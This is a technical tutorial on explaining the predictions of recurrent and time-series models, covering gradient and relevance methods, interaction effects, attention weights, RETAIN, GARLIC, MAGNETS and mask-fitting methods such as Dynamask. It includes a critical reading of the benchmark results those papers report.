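Ordinary LSTMs and GRUs have nonlinear updates, so every method for them involves some approximation or convention. The method that needs the least computation multiplies each input by the gradient of the score. This gives exactly w(s)·x(s) in a linear model, but in a nonlinear one the gradient is only the slope at one point. If the score is tanh(x) and x is 3, the output is 0.995, but the slope is about 0.01, so gradient times input is only 0.03. Integrated gradients, a variant, averages the slope along a path from a replacement value to the actual input. With a replacement value of zero, it gives the full 0.995 in this example.

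Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the class score. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units that feed it, in proportion to each one's activation times its connecting weight, so the total stays the same apart from what goes to constants and a small stabilising term. Gates need a separate rule because an LSTM multiplies them by a signal. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives all the credit to the signal, on the grounds that a gate controls the flow of information without being information itself. For a simplified LSTM, the paper shows that credit passing back through the memory cell is multiplied by the forget gate at every step, so the forget gates take the place of the 0.9 in the example.

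*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) describes this rule as treating gates as weights specific to a time step. It also notes that relevance propagation equals gradient times input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, but an LSTM uses other nonlinearities. Both methods passed the subtraction test in the earlier comparison by Arras and colleagues, while rules that gave the gates a share of the relevance failed. RETAIN, an attention model for medical records, avoids much of the problem by applying its weights to representations of the inputs rather than to recurrent states.

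### What one number per step leaves out

Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two steps contains a 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the exclusive-or function, which a recurrent network can compute by updating its hidden state at the second step. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.

Zeroing either step, as occlusion does, raises the output from 0 to 1, so each step gets a contribution of −1. These add up to −2, although the outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 0) are the same. Shapley values avoid this mismatch. Starting from (0, 0), whichever step is changed to 1 first adds 1 to the output and the other subtracts 1, so each step's contribution averages zero over the two orders. But a model that always outputs 0 would get the same two zeros. No other pair of numbers would capture this interaction either, because the effect of each step reverses when the other changes.

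What is missing is a number for the pair. Writing v(S) for the output when only the steps in S keep their values, the interaction between steps 1 and 2 is

v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

This expression would be zero for an additive model. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots, averages it over different sets of other inputs. It interprets positive values as a sign that two inputs complement each other, and negative values as a sign of redundancy or suppression. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) adds explicit interaction terms because Shapley values describe only individual features. The amount of computation grows quickly with sequence length. The 2,844 steps of the Rock sequences form about four million pairs, not counting larger groups.

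Averaging over orders is still useful when the interactions are milder. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026), on finding where actions start and end in video, restores an input's steps in many random orders, because the effect of restoring a step depends on which others are already present. Averaging still gives one number per step, with the interactions divided among the steps.

Language has many such interactions. Arras and colleagues applied relevance propagation to an LSTM that rates the sentiment of film reviews. The average relevance of "very" was 1.1 towards the positive prediction in phrases like "very good" and 0.8 towards the negative prediction in phrases like "very bad". In "not good", the relevance towards the negative prediction was 2.5 for "not" and −1.4 for "good". These numbers are reasonable for each phrase, but a reader can't tell from them that "very" strengthens the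 word after it or that "not" reverses it.

### Do such scores fail by construction?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), dated July, makes a more sweeping objection. Neighbouring steps in a time series are usually correlated, and the paper argues that standard scores therefore confuse direct influence with influence that passes through another step. It sets two conditions for a good score:

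- Two models that agree on all realistic inputs must get the same scores.
- A step must get zero if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other steps are known.

The paper tests these conditions with three small forecasting models of two steps. The first uses only step 2, which is correlated with step 1, so step 1 should get zero. The second uses both steps, so step 1 should get more than zero. In the third, step 2 is always an exact multiple δ of step 1, and the forecast is

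β·x(2) + γ·(x(2) − δ·x(1)).

The bracket is zero on all realistic data, so step 1 must score zero here too by the paper's criterion. None of the four Shapley-type and local-approximation methods or the four gradient methods produced the required result on all three models.

These results do not justify the conclusion that such methods fail "by construction". The paper sketches a proof that SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, must give credit to step 1 in a model like the first, but in the paper's experiment SHAP gave that step 0.00. A result from Chen and colleagues explains why. The version of the Shapley value that varies each input independently gives zero to any input that a linear model does not use. The proof sketch fits the other version, which fills in missing inputs from their correlations with the known ones. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mortality model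 trained without body mass index. The first version gave body mass index no credit, while the second gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model used.

SHAP and the gradient methods did give step 1 a positive score in the third model. Whether that is an error depends on what the explanation is meant to show. The formula uses step 1, with a coefficient of −γδ, and this would become visible if a faulty sensor broke the exact relation between the steps. Chen and colleagues argue that one has to choose between being true to the model and being true to the data. They recommend being true to the model when explaining what it computed, and in that case crediting step 1 is correct.

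If each step determines the other, neither adds information once the other is known, so the second condition requires a score of zero for both, even for a model that multiplies step 2 by β. The first condition requires the same scores for a model that uses only step 1 and one that uses only step 2, provided their forecasts agree on realistic data. A score that meets this condition therefore cannot show which step the model uses. The paper reports scores only for step 1, so its tables do not show the problem.

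The objection also does not rule out using one number per step. Dynamask, which fits a mask to a trained model, gave the required result on all three models, although its score for the real influence in the second was only 0.01, compared with 0.42 for SHAP. The paper proposes replacing ordinary scores with a table indexed by source variable, target variable and time step. With one source variable and one target, that table again has one number per step. It has no entry for a pair of steps acting together, so it could not express the exclusive-or either.

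The argument also concerns global explanations of forecasting models, not explanations of a single classification. Its warning about unrealistic inputs is the most useful part. *GRAIL* (2026) points out that most methods for time series still fill "absent" steps with fixed values that take the data outside its normal range. Contributions in a linear readout avoid this because they use only hidden states that the model actually computed.

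### How to read a linear readout

1. Choose one input and two classes, normally the predicted class and the runner-up.
2. Subtract the runner-up's weights from those of the predicted class, separately for each hidden unit at each step.
3. Record the activations as they enter the readout, after any ReLU. To learn what sets this input apart from others, subtract the average activations.
4. Multiply weights by activations unit by unit, and only then add up the results within each step.
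5. Check the total. With the original activations, the contributions plus any difference between the classes' constants must equal the score gap. With averages subtracted, they must equal the change in the gap from its value at the average activations.
6. Label the plot "contribution of hidden states". For a claim about inputs, trace the credit back, using the exact formula if the recurrence is linear and relevance propagation or gradients if it is not.
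7. If two steps may act together, change each one alone and then both, and compute the interaction.
8. For a claim about a class in general, repeat the calculation on many inputs and report the spread of the contributions as well as their average.

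## Computing the weights from the input with attention

A fixed readout uses the same weights at position 437 of every review. Attention computes new weights for each sequence, so a model can weight "dreadful" heavily wherever the word appears.

### Score, softmax, weighted sum

Additive attention, a common form in recurrent classifiers, has three steps.

1. A small network scores each hidden state: e(t) = wᵀ·tanh(W·h(t) + b). Training sets w, W and b, which are the same at every time step.
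2. The softmax function, this time running across time steps instead of classes, turns the scores into weights α(t).
3. The model adds up the weighted states, c = α(1)·h(1) + … + α(T)·h(T), and the readout computes the class scores V·c.

*Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi, 2020) describes a simpler version in which the score is wᵀ·h(t) + b.

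In the toy model, the readings 4, 0 and 2 produce the hidden states 4, 2 and 3. If the score is tanh(h(t) − 3), the calculation goes as follows.

| Step | Hidden state | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.76 | 2.14 | 0.59 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.76 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The weighted sum is 3.46. With these weights held fixed, the first reading accounts for 84% of the sum, even though the weight on the first state is only 0.59, because the reading's effect carries over into the later states.

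If the third reading is 4 instead of 2, the hidden states are 4, 2 and 5, and the weights become 0.41, 0.09 and 0.50. The first state is unchanged, but its weight drops from 0.59 to 0.41 because the weights must sum to one. The same step can therefore have a lower attention weight in one sequence than in another.

### Compared with fixed readout weights

Attention needs far fewer parameters than the fixed readout, and their number does not depend on sequence length. For the Rock data, with 64 hidden units and 64 units in the scoring network, the attention and readout together would have 4,480 weights, compared with 728,064 for the fixed readout.

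Sequences can have different lengths without padding, since softmax works on any number of scores. But the average weight in a sequence of T steps is 1/T, so a weight of 0.1 is low in a sequence of five steps and very high in one of 1,000.

Attention suits events that can happen at any time because its weights depend on the input. But for the same reason, the weights describe only one sequence, not a class in general.

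The fixed readout also has a separate positive or negative weight for every class and hidden unit at each step. Attention has one non-negative number per step, which all the classes and hidden units share. What distinguishes the classes is V. Multiplying out the sum gives

f(x) = α(1)·V·h(1) + … + α(T)·V·h(T),

so the contribution of a hidden state is α(t)·V·h(t). A heat map of α shows only the first factor.

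### How hidden states lose their words

The second factor can make the first almost irrelevant. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that V·h(t), plus the readout's constant, is the score the model would give if all the attention were on step t. They turned each word's score into a probability. In an example from an ordinary bidirectional LSTM, most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Almost any set of weights would then produce the same answer, so the weights cannot identify which words produced it.

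Tutek and Šnajder attribute this to the training task. The classifier learns only from the label of the whole text, so h(t) doesn't have to keep any information about word t. The LSTM can discard that information and store evidence from the rest of the sentence instead.

They tried four ways of keeping each state close to its word:

- appending the word's embedding (the vector that represents it in the input) to the hidden state;
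- adding the embedding to the hidden state;
- "tying", which penalises the squared distance between the state and the embedding during training;
- masked language modelling, which hides 15% of the words and trains the model to predict them as a second task.

On film reviews with additive attention, shuffling the weights of the ordinary model lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 88.3 to 74.9. With tying, shuffling lowered F1 much further, from 87.1 to 43.8. Masked language modelling increased the drop less, with F1 falling from 87.5 to 61.0, and appending the embedding barely changed it, perhaps because a classifier can ignore the extra numbers. Tying also moved the average single-word probability from 0.625 to 0.533, close to the neutral value of 0.5, and roughly doubled an estimate of the information that states share with their words.

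After tying, the answer depends much more on the weights. This dependence is necessary for the weights to explain the answer, but not sufficient, because a state can resemble its own word and still contain evidence from other words. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful weights as those that fall on words a human reader would consider relevant. This is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, and most of the datasets had no human labels of relevant words to check the weights against.

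The remedy may also work less well in deeper networks. In a preliminary experiment with a three-layer LSTM, replacing the trained weights with equal ones lowered the tied model's score on the film reviews by only 7.6 points, compared with 56.2 points for one layer. Not every ordinary model has the problem. In a task about diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, any change to the weights reduced F1 to zero, because a few words identified the positive class.

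### A high weight can count against the prediction

Suppose a model puts a weight of 0.6 on a state with V·h = −1 and 0.4 on a state with V·h = 3. The score is −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6, so the model predicts the class even though the state with the higher weight lowered the class's score. A heat map of the weights would make that state look like the main reason for the prediction.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the part of the input with the largest explanation weight, ignoring sign, and removes it. It then computes

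ΔC = confidence with the full input − confidence after removal,

where confidence is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. A violation occurs when ΔC and the explanation weight have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so for them a violation means that the model became more confident without its most heavily weighted input. The results are averages over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

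Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets. For LSTMs, convolutional networks and similar models with attention, raw attention weights had a violation rate of 30.9%, compared with 42.5% for random explanations. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the rate to 6.9%. In a model with a linear readout, the gradient of a class score with respect to α(t) is V·h(t), so this product is the contribution. On transformers, which rely on attention throughout, raw weights were barely better than random explanations (45.4% against 46.8%).

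Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention mainly to the missing sign. Their violation rates for two text datasets and one dataset of questions about images suggest a second cause.

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
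| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying the attention weights by the sign keeps the same input ranked highest and corrects only its direction. Multiplying by the size keeps every value positive but can change which input ranks highest, and this alone helped at least as much as multiplying by the sign. So besides lacking a sign, raw attention often gives the wrong input the highest weight.

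The test is also limited because it examines only the top-ranked input and counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small.

### RETAIN: weights on the raw visits

An older design, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), avoids both problems by applying signed weights to the inputs themselves. It is a model for medical records in which each time step is a visit. The input x(j) for visit j is a list of zeros and ones showing which diagnoses, drugs and procedures the record contains. The prediction takes five steps.

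1. Multiply the visit by a learned matrix to get its embedding, v(j) = E·x(j), which depends on that visit alone.
2. Run one recurrent network over the embeddings, from the latest visit back to the first. Score each of its states and apply softmax, which gives one weight α(j) per visit.
3. Run a second recurrent network in the same order. From each of its states, compute a vector β(j) with one entry between −1 and 1 for every entry of the embedding.
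4. Add up the weighted embeddings, c = Σ α(j)·(β(j) ⊙ v(j)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.
5. Compute the class score V·c plus a constant, and turn it into a probability.

The hidden states of the two networks set the weights but are not part of the sum, so the score is easy to take apart. The embedding of a visit is the sum of the columns of E that belong to its codes: v(j) = Σ x(j,k)·E(k), over all codes k. Putting this into step 4 gives the contribution of code k at visit j:

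ω(j,k) = α(j) · V·(β(j) ⊙ E(k)) · x(j,k).

The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score. For example, suppose a visit has two codes, with α = 0.5, β = (0.8, −0.4) and V = (1, 1). The code with the column (1, 0.5) contributes 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30, and the code with the column (0.2, 1.5) contributes 0.5 × (0.16 − 0.60) = −0.22. Choi and colleagues suggest finding influential visits by looking for the largest α, but this visit has half of all the attention and adds only 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 to the score.

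The formula treats α and β as fixed, although both depend on other visits. The networks read the visits backwards, so β(j) depends on visit j and all later visits, while the softmax makes α(j) depend on the whole record. Deleting a code removes its contribution ω, but it can also change the weights on all the other codes, which ω does not measure.

The paper's case study shows that the second effect can be large. For one patient with skin problems followed by heart problems, the model put the risk of heart failure at 24.7%. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the risk fell to 9.0%. Both records contain the same codes, so the entire difference comes from the weights. In another version they added two kinds of drug for irregular heart rhythm, and the risk fell to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, but the positive contributions of two heart diagnoses at the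 last visit also shrank. Part of the drugs' effect on the prediction therefore shows up in the plot under the diagnoses. (Choi and colleagues take the lower risk as a sign that proper medication can help the patient, but it shows only how the model responds.)

The data came from the American health system Sutter Health and covered 263,683 patients and 14.4 million visits. The heart failure task used 3,884 patients who developed the condition and 28,903 who did not, with records from the 18 months before the diagnosis date. RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.871, matching a two-layer recurrent network. Ordinary attention over recurrent states reached 0.862, and logistic regression on counts of codes reached 0.790. The evidence for the explanations was much more limited, with only that one patient and no removal test.

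De Bois and colleagues adapted RETAIN to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead for twelve people with diabetes. The adapted model was almost as accurate as an LSTM, and reading the sequence backwards brought no benefit. They examined the absolute values of the contributions across many predictions and found that the model did not use signal values more than an hour old.

### GARLIC: attention before and after the recurrence

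*GARLIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines recurrence and attention in a model for intensive care, where most measurements are missing at any given hour. The model fills each gap with a value that drifts from the last reading towards the average. A learned graph then passes information between signals such as heart rate and blood pressure. At each time step, attention weights combine the signals into one vector. A GRU processes these vectors in order, and a second set of attention weights combines the GRU's states over time.

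To explain a prediction, Wang and colleagues multiply the signal weights by the time weights. They trace the result back through the graph and divide the credit for filled-in values among the real measurements of the same signal. To check the ranking, they retrained the model from scratch on half of each patient's data, and they applied the same test to RETAIN. The table gives both models' AUC, in per cent, for predicting death in hospital and sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection).

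| Data kept | GARLIC, death | GARLIC, sepsis | RETAIN, death | RETAIN, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.4 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 78.1 |
| Top-ranked half | 85.6 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| Random half | 74.7 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 69.1 |
| Bottom-ranked half | 71.1 | 82.5 | 76.2 | 73.3 |

GARLIC lost little accuracy when it used only the top-ranked half of the measurements and much more when it used only the bottom half, which is good evidence that its ranking finds useful measurements. RETAIN's ranking did poorly, since its bottom half was almost as useful as its top half and better than a random half. RETAIN's accuracy on sepsis was also well below the 88 to 89% of simple recurrent networks, although it had matched them on heart failure.

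Wang and colleagues also report a significance test for the expected order (all, top, random, bottom). RETAIN passed it on both tasks, even though its bottom half outperformed the random half in both. GARLIC's pass on the same test therefore adds little evidence beyond the figures themselves.

A measurement can be useful without having driven a particular prediction. The formula for the scores leaves out both the GRU and the final classifier, although Wang and colleagues describe the scores as fully consistent with the model's computation. Removing the GRU lowered the AUC by 9.5 points for death and 15.7 for sepsis, so the formula omits a part that the model's performance depends on heavily. Because the formula omits the classifier, readers also cannot tell from the scores whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk.

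The learned graph is an even weaker explanation, because it changed with the random seed. Wang and colleagues averaged it over five runs and asked five language models whether its connections made medical sense. Four of the five models judged more than 80% of the connections reasonable, which is evidence only that the connections are plausible.

### MAGNETS: switching inputs on and off

Forest, Wei and Fink (2025), in *When, How Long and How Much?*, drop recurrence altogether. Their model, MAGNETS, predicts a number from a time series, such as a wind turbine's daily output. A convolutional network reads the series and produces ten masks for each input channel. These masks contain only zeros and ones, and they are part of the model itself. For each mask, the model adds up the input values that the mask keeps, and two linear layers combine the sums into the prediction. The two layers amount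 to one weight r(c,m) for mask m of channel c, so the value x(c,t) contributes

x(c,t) · Σ r(c,m)·mask(c,m,t), summed over the ten masks.

As in RETAIN, the contributions have signs, refer to raw inputs and add up to the prediction, apart from a constant.

Forest and colleagues tested the masks on four artificial datasets with known rules. In the hardest, the target was a weighted sum of three areas, each defined by comparing two channels. The masks identified the important time steps with an F1 score of 0.94 or 0.95, depending on the training settings. Integrated gradients, applied to an ordinary convolutional network, scored 0.34. Part of this gap may come from the difference between the models being explained, but the masks' high score is strong evidence that they found the right time steps.

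The scoring merged all the channels at each time step, so the result is not evidence that the weights show the right channels. In one of the easier datasets, the target is the area under channel 1 while channel 2 is above 0.5. A model can solve this perfectly with a mask on channel 1 alone. Channel 2's contribution would then be zero, although it determines when the mask is on, and its influence would be hidden inside the convolutional network. RETAIN has the same gap, because other visits affect a contribution through its weights.

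On real data, MAGNETS nearly matched the convolutional network for wind power, but its error was three times the network's for benzene levels in air. Forest and colleagues examined its explanations on one real dataset, about damage to a bridge. The important masks picked out peaks in train load and the bridge's displacement at the same moments. The researchers suggest that damage depends on how far the bridge moves under heavy trains, but they did not test this by changing the load and checking whether the masks and the prediction changed too.

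## Fitting a mask to a trained model

MAGNETS learns its masks as part of the model during training. One can also fit a mask to a model that is already trained, without changing it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted this idea from image classification to time series in a method called Dynamask. For a single input, Dynamask searches for a small set of values that would be enough to produce the same prediction if the rest were made uninformative.

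### The algorithm

For an input with T time steps and D variables, the mask is a table of the same size, with a number m(t,i) between 0 and 1 for variable i at step t. A 1 keeps the input value, a 0 replaces it, and anything in between mixes the input value with the replacement. Dynamask computes the replacement from the same variable at nearby steps, using one of three rules. For example, each rule below gives a different replacement for the middle reading of the sequence 4, 0, 5 when its mask value is 0.

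- **Moving average.** The masked value is m·x + (1 − m)·μ, where μ is the average over the step itself and W steps on either side. With W = 1, the 0 becomes 3.
- **Past average.** The formula is the same, but μ covers only the current step and the W steps before it, which suits forecasting. The 0 becomes 2.
- **Temporal blur.** The masked value is a weighted average of all steps, where a step at distance k has weight exp(−k²/2σ²) and σ = σmax·(1 − m). A lower mask value gives a wider blur. With σmax = 1, the 0 becomes 2.47.

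The best mask minimises a sum of three terms:

error + λa·size + λc·jumps

The error term compares the model's output for the masked input with its original output, using cross-entropy for classification and the squared difference for regression.

For the size term, the user chooses a fraction a of the inputs to keep. Dynamask sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and takes their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by ones, where the fraction of ones is a. If the mask is (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) and a is one third, Dynamask compares the sorted values 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 with 0, 0, 1, and the penalty is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.41. This term controls how many inputs the mask keeps and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

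The jumps term adds up the changes in the mask from one step to the next. For the same mask, it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The term is optional and makes sense if important events last for several steps.

The procedure is as follows.

1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Build the masked input and run the model on it.
3. Compute the gradient of the three-term sum with respect to the mask. The model's own weights stay fixed.
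4. Move the mask values a little in the direction that lowers the sum, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
5. Raise λa slightly and return to step 2, typically 1,000 times. The error dominates at first, and the size term later forces the mask to become almost binary.
6. Repeat all this for several values of a, and choose the smallest a whose error is below a set tolerance.

In their main experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar give the tolerance as 0.9 times the error of a mask that keeps everything. But that mask leaves the model's output unchanged, and cross-entropy is lowest when the original and masked outputs are identical, so no mask could meet that tolerance under the error as they define it. Anyone using the method should instead set the tolerance slightly above that minimum.

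### One number per time step

Dynamask normally gives a separate number for every variable at every step. To get one number per step, all the variables can share a mask value:

masked x(t,i) = m(t)·x(t,i) + (1 − m(t))·μ(t,i)

The fraction a then refers to time steps, and the gradient of the error with respect to m(t) is a sum over variables, Σ g(t,i)·(x(t,i) − μ(t,i)), where g(t,i) is the gradient with respect to the masked value. For 48 hours of records with 31 variables, this means fitting 48 coefficients instead of 1,488. Crabbé and van der Schaar mention in a footnote that a group of inputs can share one coefficient, but they do not test this.

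Averaging a finished mask over the variables is not equivalent to fitting one mask that all variables share. Suppose there are 31 variables and a prediction depends on a single blood test at hour 40. A full mask might keep only that value from hour 40, so the hour would average 1/31, or 0.03, while an hour with three marginally useful values kept would average 0.10. A shared mask would have to keep all of hour 40, including the 30 values that do not matter.

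### Finding planted steps

Crabbé and van der Schaar first explained a known formula instead of a trained model. The inputs had 50 steps and 50 variables, but only five consecutive steps affected the output. At those steps, the output was the sum of the squares of about half the variables. They measured precision (the share of selected inputs that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant inputs that the method selects), averaging each over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. Dynamask's recall was 0.68, while occlusion, integrated gradients and two other methods scored between 0.14 and 0.16. Precision was at least 0.99 for all five methods.

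The gap in recall between occlusion and Dynamask is misleading. Occlusion had a precision of 1.00 across the cut-offs, so it must have ranked the inputs that matter above the rest. Its recall was low because its scores grow with the squared values, and most of the scores are small compared with the largest. Dynamask pushes its scores to 0 or 1, which raises its recall, but occlusion's uneven scores give more information about how much each input contributed.

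The second experiment used a trained GRU. Each sequence had 200 steps and three variables, and switched between two regimes. One variable determined the label in the first regime and another in the second, so exactly a third of the inputs mattered. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, later repeated the experiment and attributed the differences in some results to problems in Dynamask's original code.

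| Method | Precision, original | Recall, original | Precision, repeat | Recall, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| RETAIN's attention | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Dynamask beat RETAIN both times, but RETAIN's weights explain RETAIN, not the GRU, so the comparison shows only which scores better fit the rule behind the data. Dynamask's lead in precision over integrated gradients disappeared in the repeat. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) measured a precision of only 0.34 for Dynamask on a task of the same name and origin, which is about what random selection would give if a third of the inputs matter.

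Crabbé and van der Schaar also point out that Dynamask marked 32% of the inputs as important, close to the third that actually were, while integrated gradients marked 87%. However, they only tried values of a between 0.15 and 0.35, so Dynamask could hardly have marked many more.

### Hospital records

To test Dynamask on real data, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a GRU to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records in MIMIC-III, a public database. They used a "deletion" variant of Dynamask, which searches for the inputs whose replacement changes the prediction most. They then replaced each method's top-ranked inputs with the patient's own average for each variable. The results, reported only as curves, show that replacing Dynamask's top-ranked inputs changed the predictions more than replacing those of any other method, including RETAIN.

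The test favoured Dynamask, though, which replaced values with a moving average over 48 hours on either side, in effect the patient's own average. The mask had therefore been optimised for almost exactly what the test measured, and the other methods had not.

Enguehard reports results for a similar GRU. Replacing the fifth of the inputs that Dynamask ranked highest with the patient's averages left 99.0% of predictions unchanged, compared with 98.9% for RETAIN's ranking (lower is better). Replacing them with zeros left 97.5% unchanged for Dynamask and 97.1% for RETAIN. On this evidence, Dynamask has no advantage over RETAIN's attention weights on hospital records.

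### What to put in place of a masked value

A local average can contain the information the mask is supposed to remove. If a patient's temperature is 40°C all day, the moving average is also 40°C, so masking the temperature changes nothing and the fever looks unimportant. Enguehard describes the opposite problem in a signal with regular spikes. Smoothing away one spike breaks the pattern and may change the prediction, so an ordinary spike can look important. Another spike would be a better replacement than the average.

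Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, therefore learns the replacement values together with the mask:

masked x = m·x + (1 − m)·NN(x)

NN is a small recurrent network that reads the whole input. Without a penalty on the size of the replacement values, it could copy the input, and a mask of zeros would then give no error. When Enguehard lowered the weight of this penalty from 1 to 0.1 in the planted experiment, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.08.

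On the hospital records, ExtremalMask did better than Dynamask, with 98.1% of predictions unchanged when the replacement was the patient's average and 94.3% when it was zero. The variables had been standardised, so zero was the average over all patients, which removes more information than a patient's own average. A version that always used zero instead of learning the replacements reached 98.1% and 95.1%, so most of the gain over Dynamask did not come from learning them. Enguehard also found that masking the last 12 hours turned every predicted death into a predicted survival, while masking early hours had little effect.

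*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) presents ContraLSP, which learns replacements that move an input closer to contrasting samples. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that Dynamask and ExtremalMask gave steadier scores over time than other methods, and that their scores rose as organ failure approached. Steady scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, especially for Dynamask, because its penalty on jumps can directly produce them.

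Even Dynamask's own three rules produce somewhat different masks. On 100 sequences from the planted experiment, masks fitted with different rules matched on 80 to 85% of the inputs. If each mask keeps about a third of the inputs, one mask omits between a fifth and a third of what another keeps.

The replacement value also affects test results. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the 10% of inputs that Dynamask ranked highest in a set of brain recordings. The classifier's performance fell to 0.82 when they replaced those inputs with averages and to 0.36 when they used zeros.

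Any replacement can also produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training, such as a single hour of normal blood pressure in the middle of a collapse. The output for that input may have little to do with how the model behaves on real patient data. An optimiser that tries a thousand masks can end up choosing one because of such an output.

### Masks from a trained network

Dynamask has to run a new optimisation for every input. This took 49.8 seconds per sequence in the planted GRU experiment, which tried 11 values of a. Fitting a mask for one hospital patient with a single value of a took 3.58 seconds, so 10,000 patients would take about ten hours.

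TimeX (Queen et al., 2023) and its successors avoid fitting a separate mask to each input by training a network on the whole dataset to produce masks. Training takes time, but afterwards each new input needs only one pass through the network. Because the network learns what works across the dataset, its mask for an unusual input may be worse than one fitted to that input.

*TimeX++* (2024) uses learned binary masks. Its network gives each input value a probability of being kept, then turns these probabilities into zeros and ones. A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the binary mask but passes the gradient back to the probabilities as if they had not been rounded.

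A second network then turns the masked series into one that resembles the training data. In the 2026 version of TimeX++, Zheng and colleagues first fill the gaps with noise based on the dataset, and the second network smooths the result. One penalty keeps the new series close to the filled-in one, and another keeps it close to the real data. These penalties make unrealistic inputs less likely but cannot rule them out. The second network could also restore some of the evidence that the mask removed. For a related reason, Enguehard rejected learning the whole perturbation without a mask. The network could move the information into a small part of the input and make the rest look unimportant.

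### The August 2026 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on datasets where the important inputs are known. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC depends only on how a method ranks the inputs, so pushing their scores towards 0 or 1 does not in itself improve the result.

| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
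| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
| TimeX++ (2026) | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |

FreqShapes has 50 steps and one variable, so its masks already have one number per time step. Dynamask ranks last among these four methods on every dataset, and integrated gradients, which needs no fitting, slightly outperforms TimeX on LowVar.

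The model being explained was always a Transformer, so these results provide little direct evidence about recurrent models. Dynamask also did much better when Zheng and colleagues removed top-ranked inputs from real data. On Freezer, a sensor dataset, replacing the top 10% of inputs ranked by Dynamask with zeros reduced performance to 0.355, slightly lower than the 0.377 for TimeX++.

The best recent comparison for recurrent models is by Jang and colleagues, who explained a single-layer GRU trained on the MIMIC-III records. They set to zero the fifth of the inputs that each method ranked most important, so a better method should leave fewer predictions unchanged. The masks with learned replacements did best, with 92.1% of predictions unchanged for ContraLSP and 93.2% for ExtremalMask, compared with 97.4% for both Dynamask and integrated gradients.

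Jang and colleagues argue that this test is unfair to methods that find both inputs that raise the predicted risk and inputs that lower it, because removing both kinds at once may leave the prediction unchanged. They instead removed the top 50 inputs one by one and added up the size of every change in the prediction. On this measure, integrated gradients scored 0.342, ExtremalMask 0.204, Dynamask 0.052, TimeX++ (the 2024 version) 0.027 and ContraLSP 0.013. Their own method, TIMING, scored 0.366. It is a form of integrated gradients that leaves random stretches of the input intact.

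The new measure is also biased, because it counts every change in the prediction, even if the prediction ends up where it started. Jang and colleagues warn that one could inflate the measure by alternating inputs that raise the prediction with inputs that lower it. The two tests suit different purposes. Masks with learned replacements are good at finding inputs that support the current prediction, while integrated gradients is better at finding all the inputs that push it in either direction.

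### When either step would do

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two steps, both steps equal 1, and the replacement value is 0.

| Steps kept | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Step 1 only | 1 |
| Step 2 only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

The masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie as the smallest that preserve the output. Dynamask starts with both values at 0.5, so its choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If the input at step 1 were 1.001, the mask (1, 0) would be slightly better, and a 0.1% difference in the input would determine which step is marked important and which irrelevant. Someone reading the mask (1, 0) would conclude that the model relied on step 1, although removing step 1 would not change the output.

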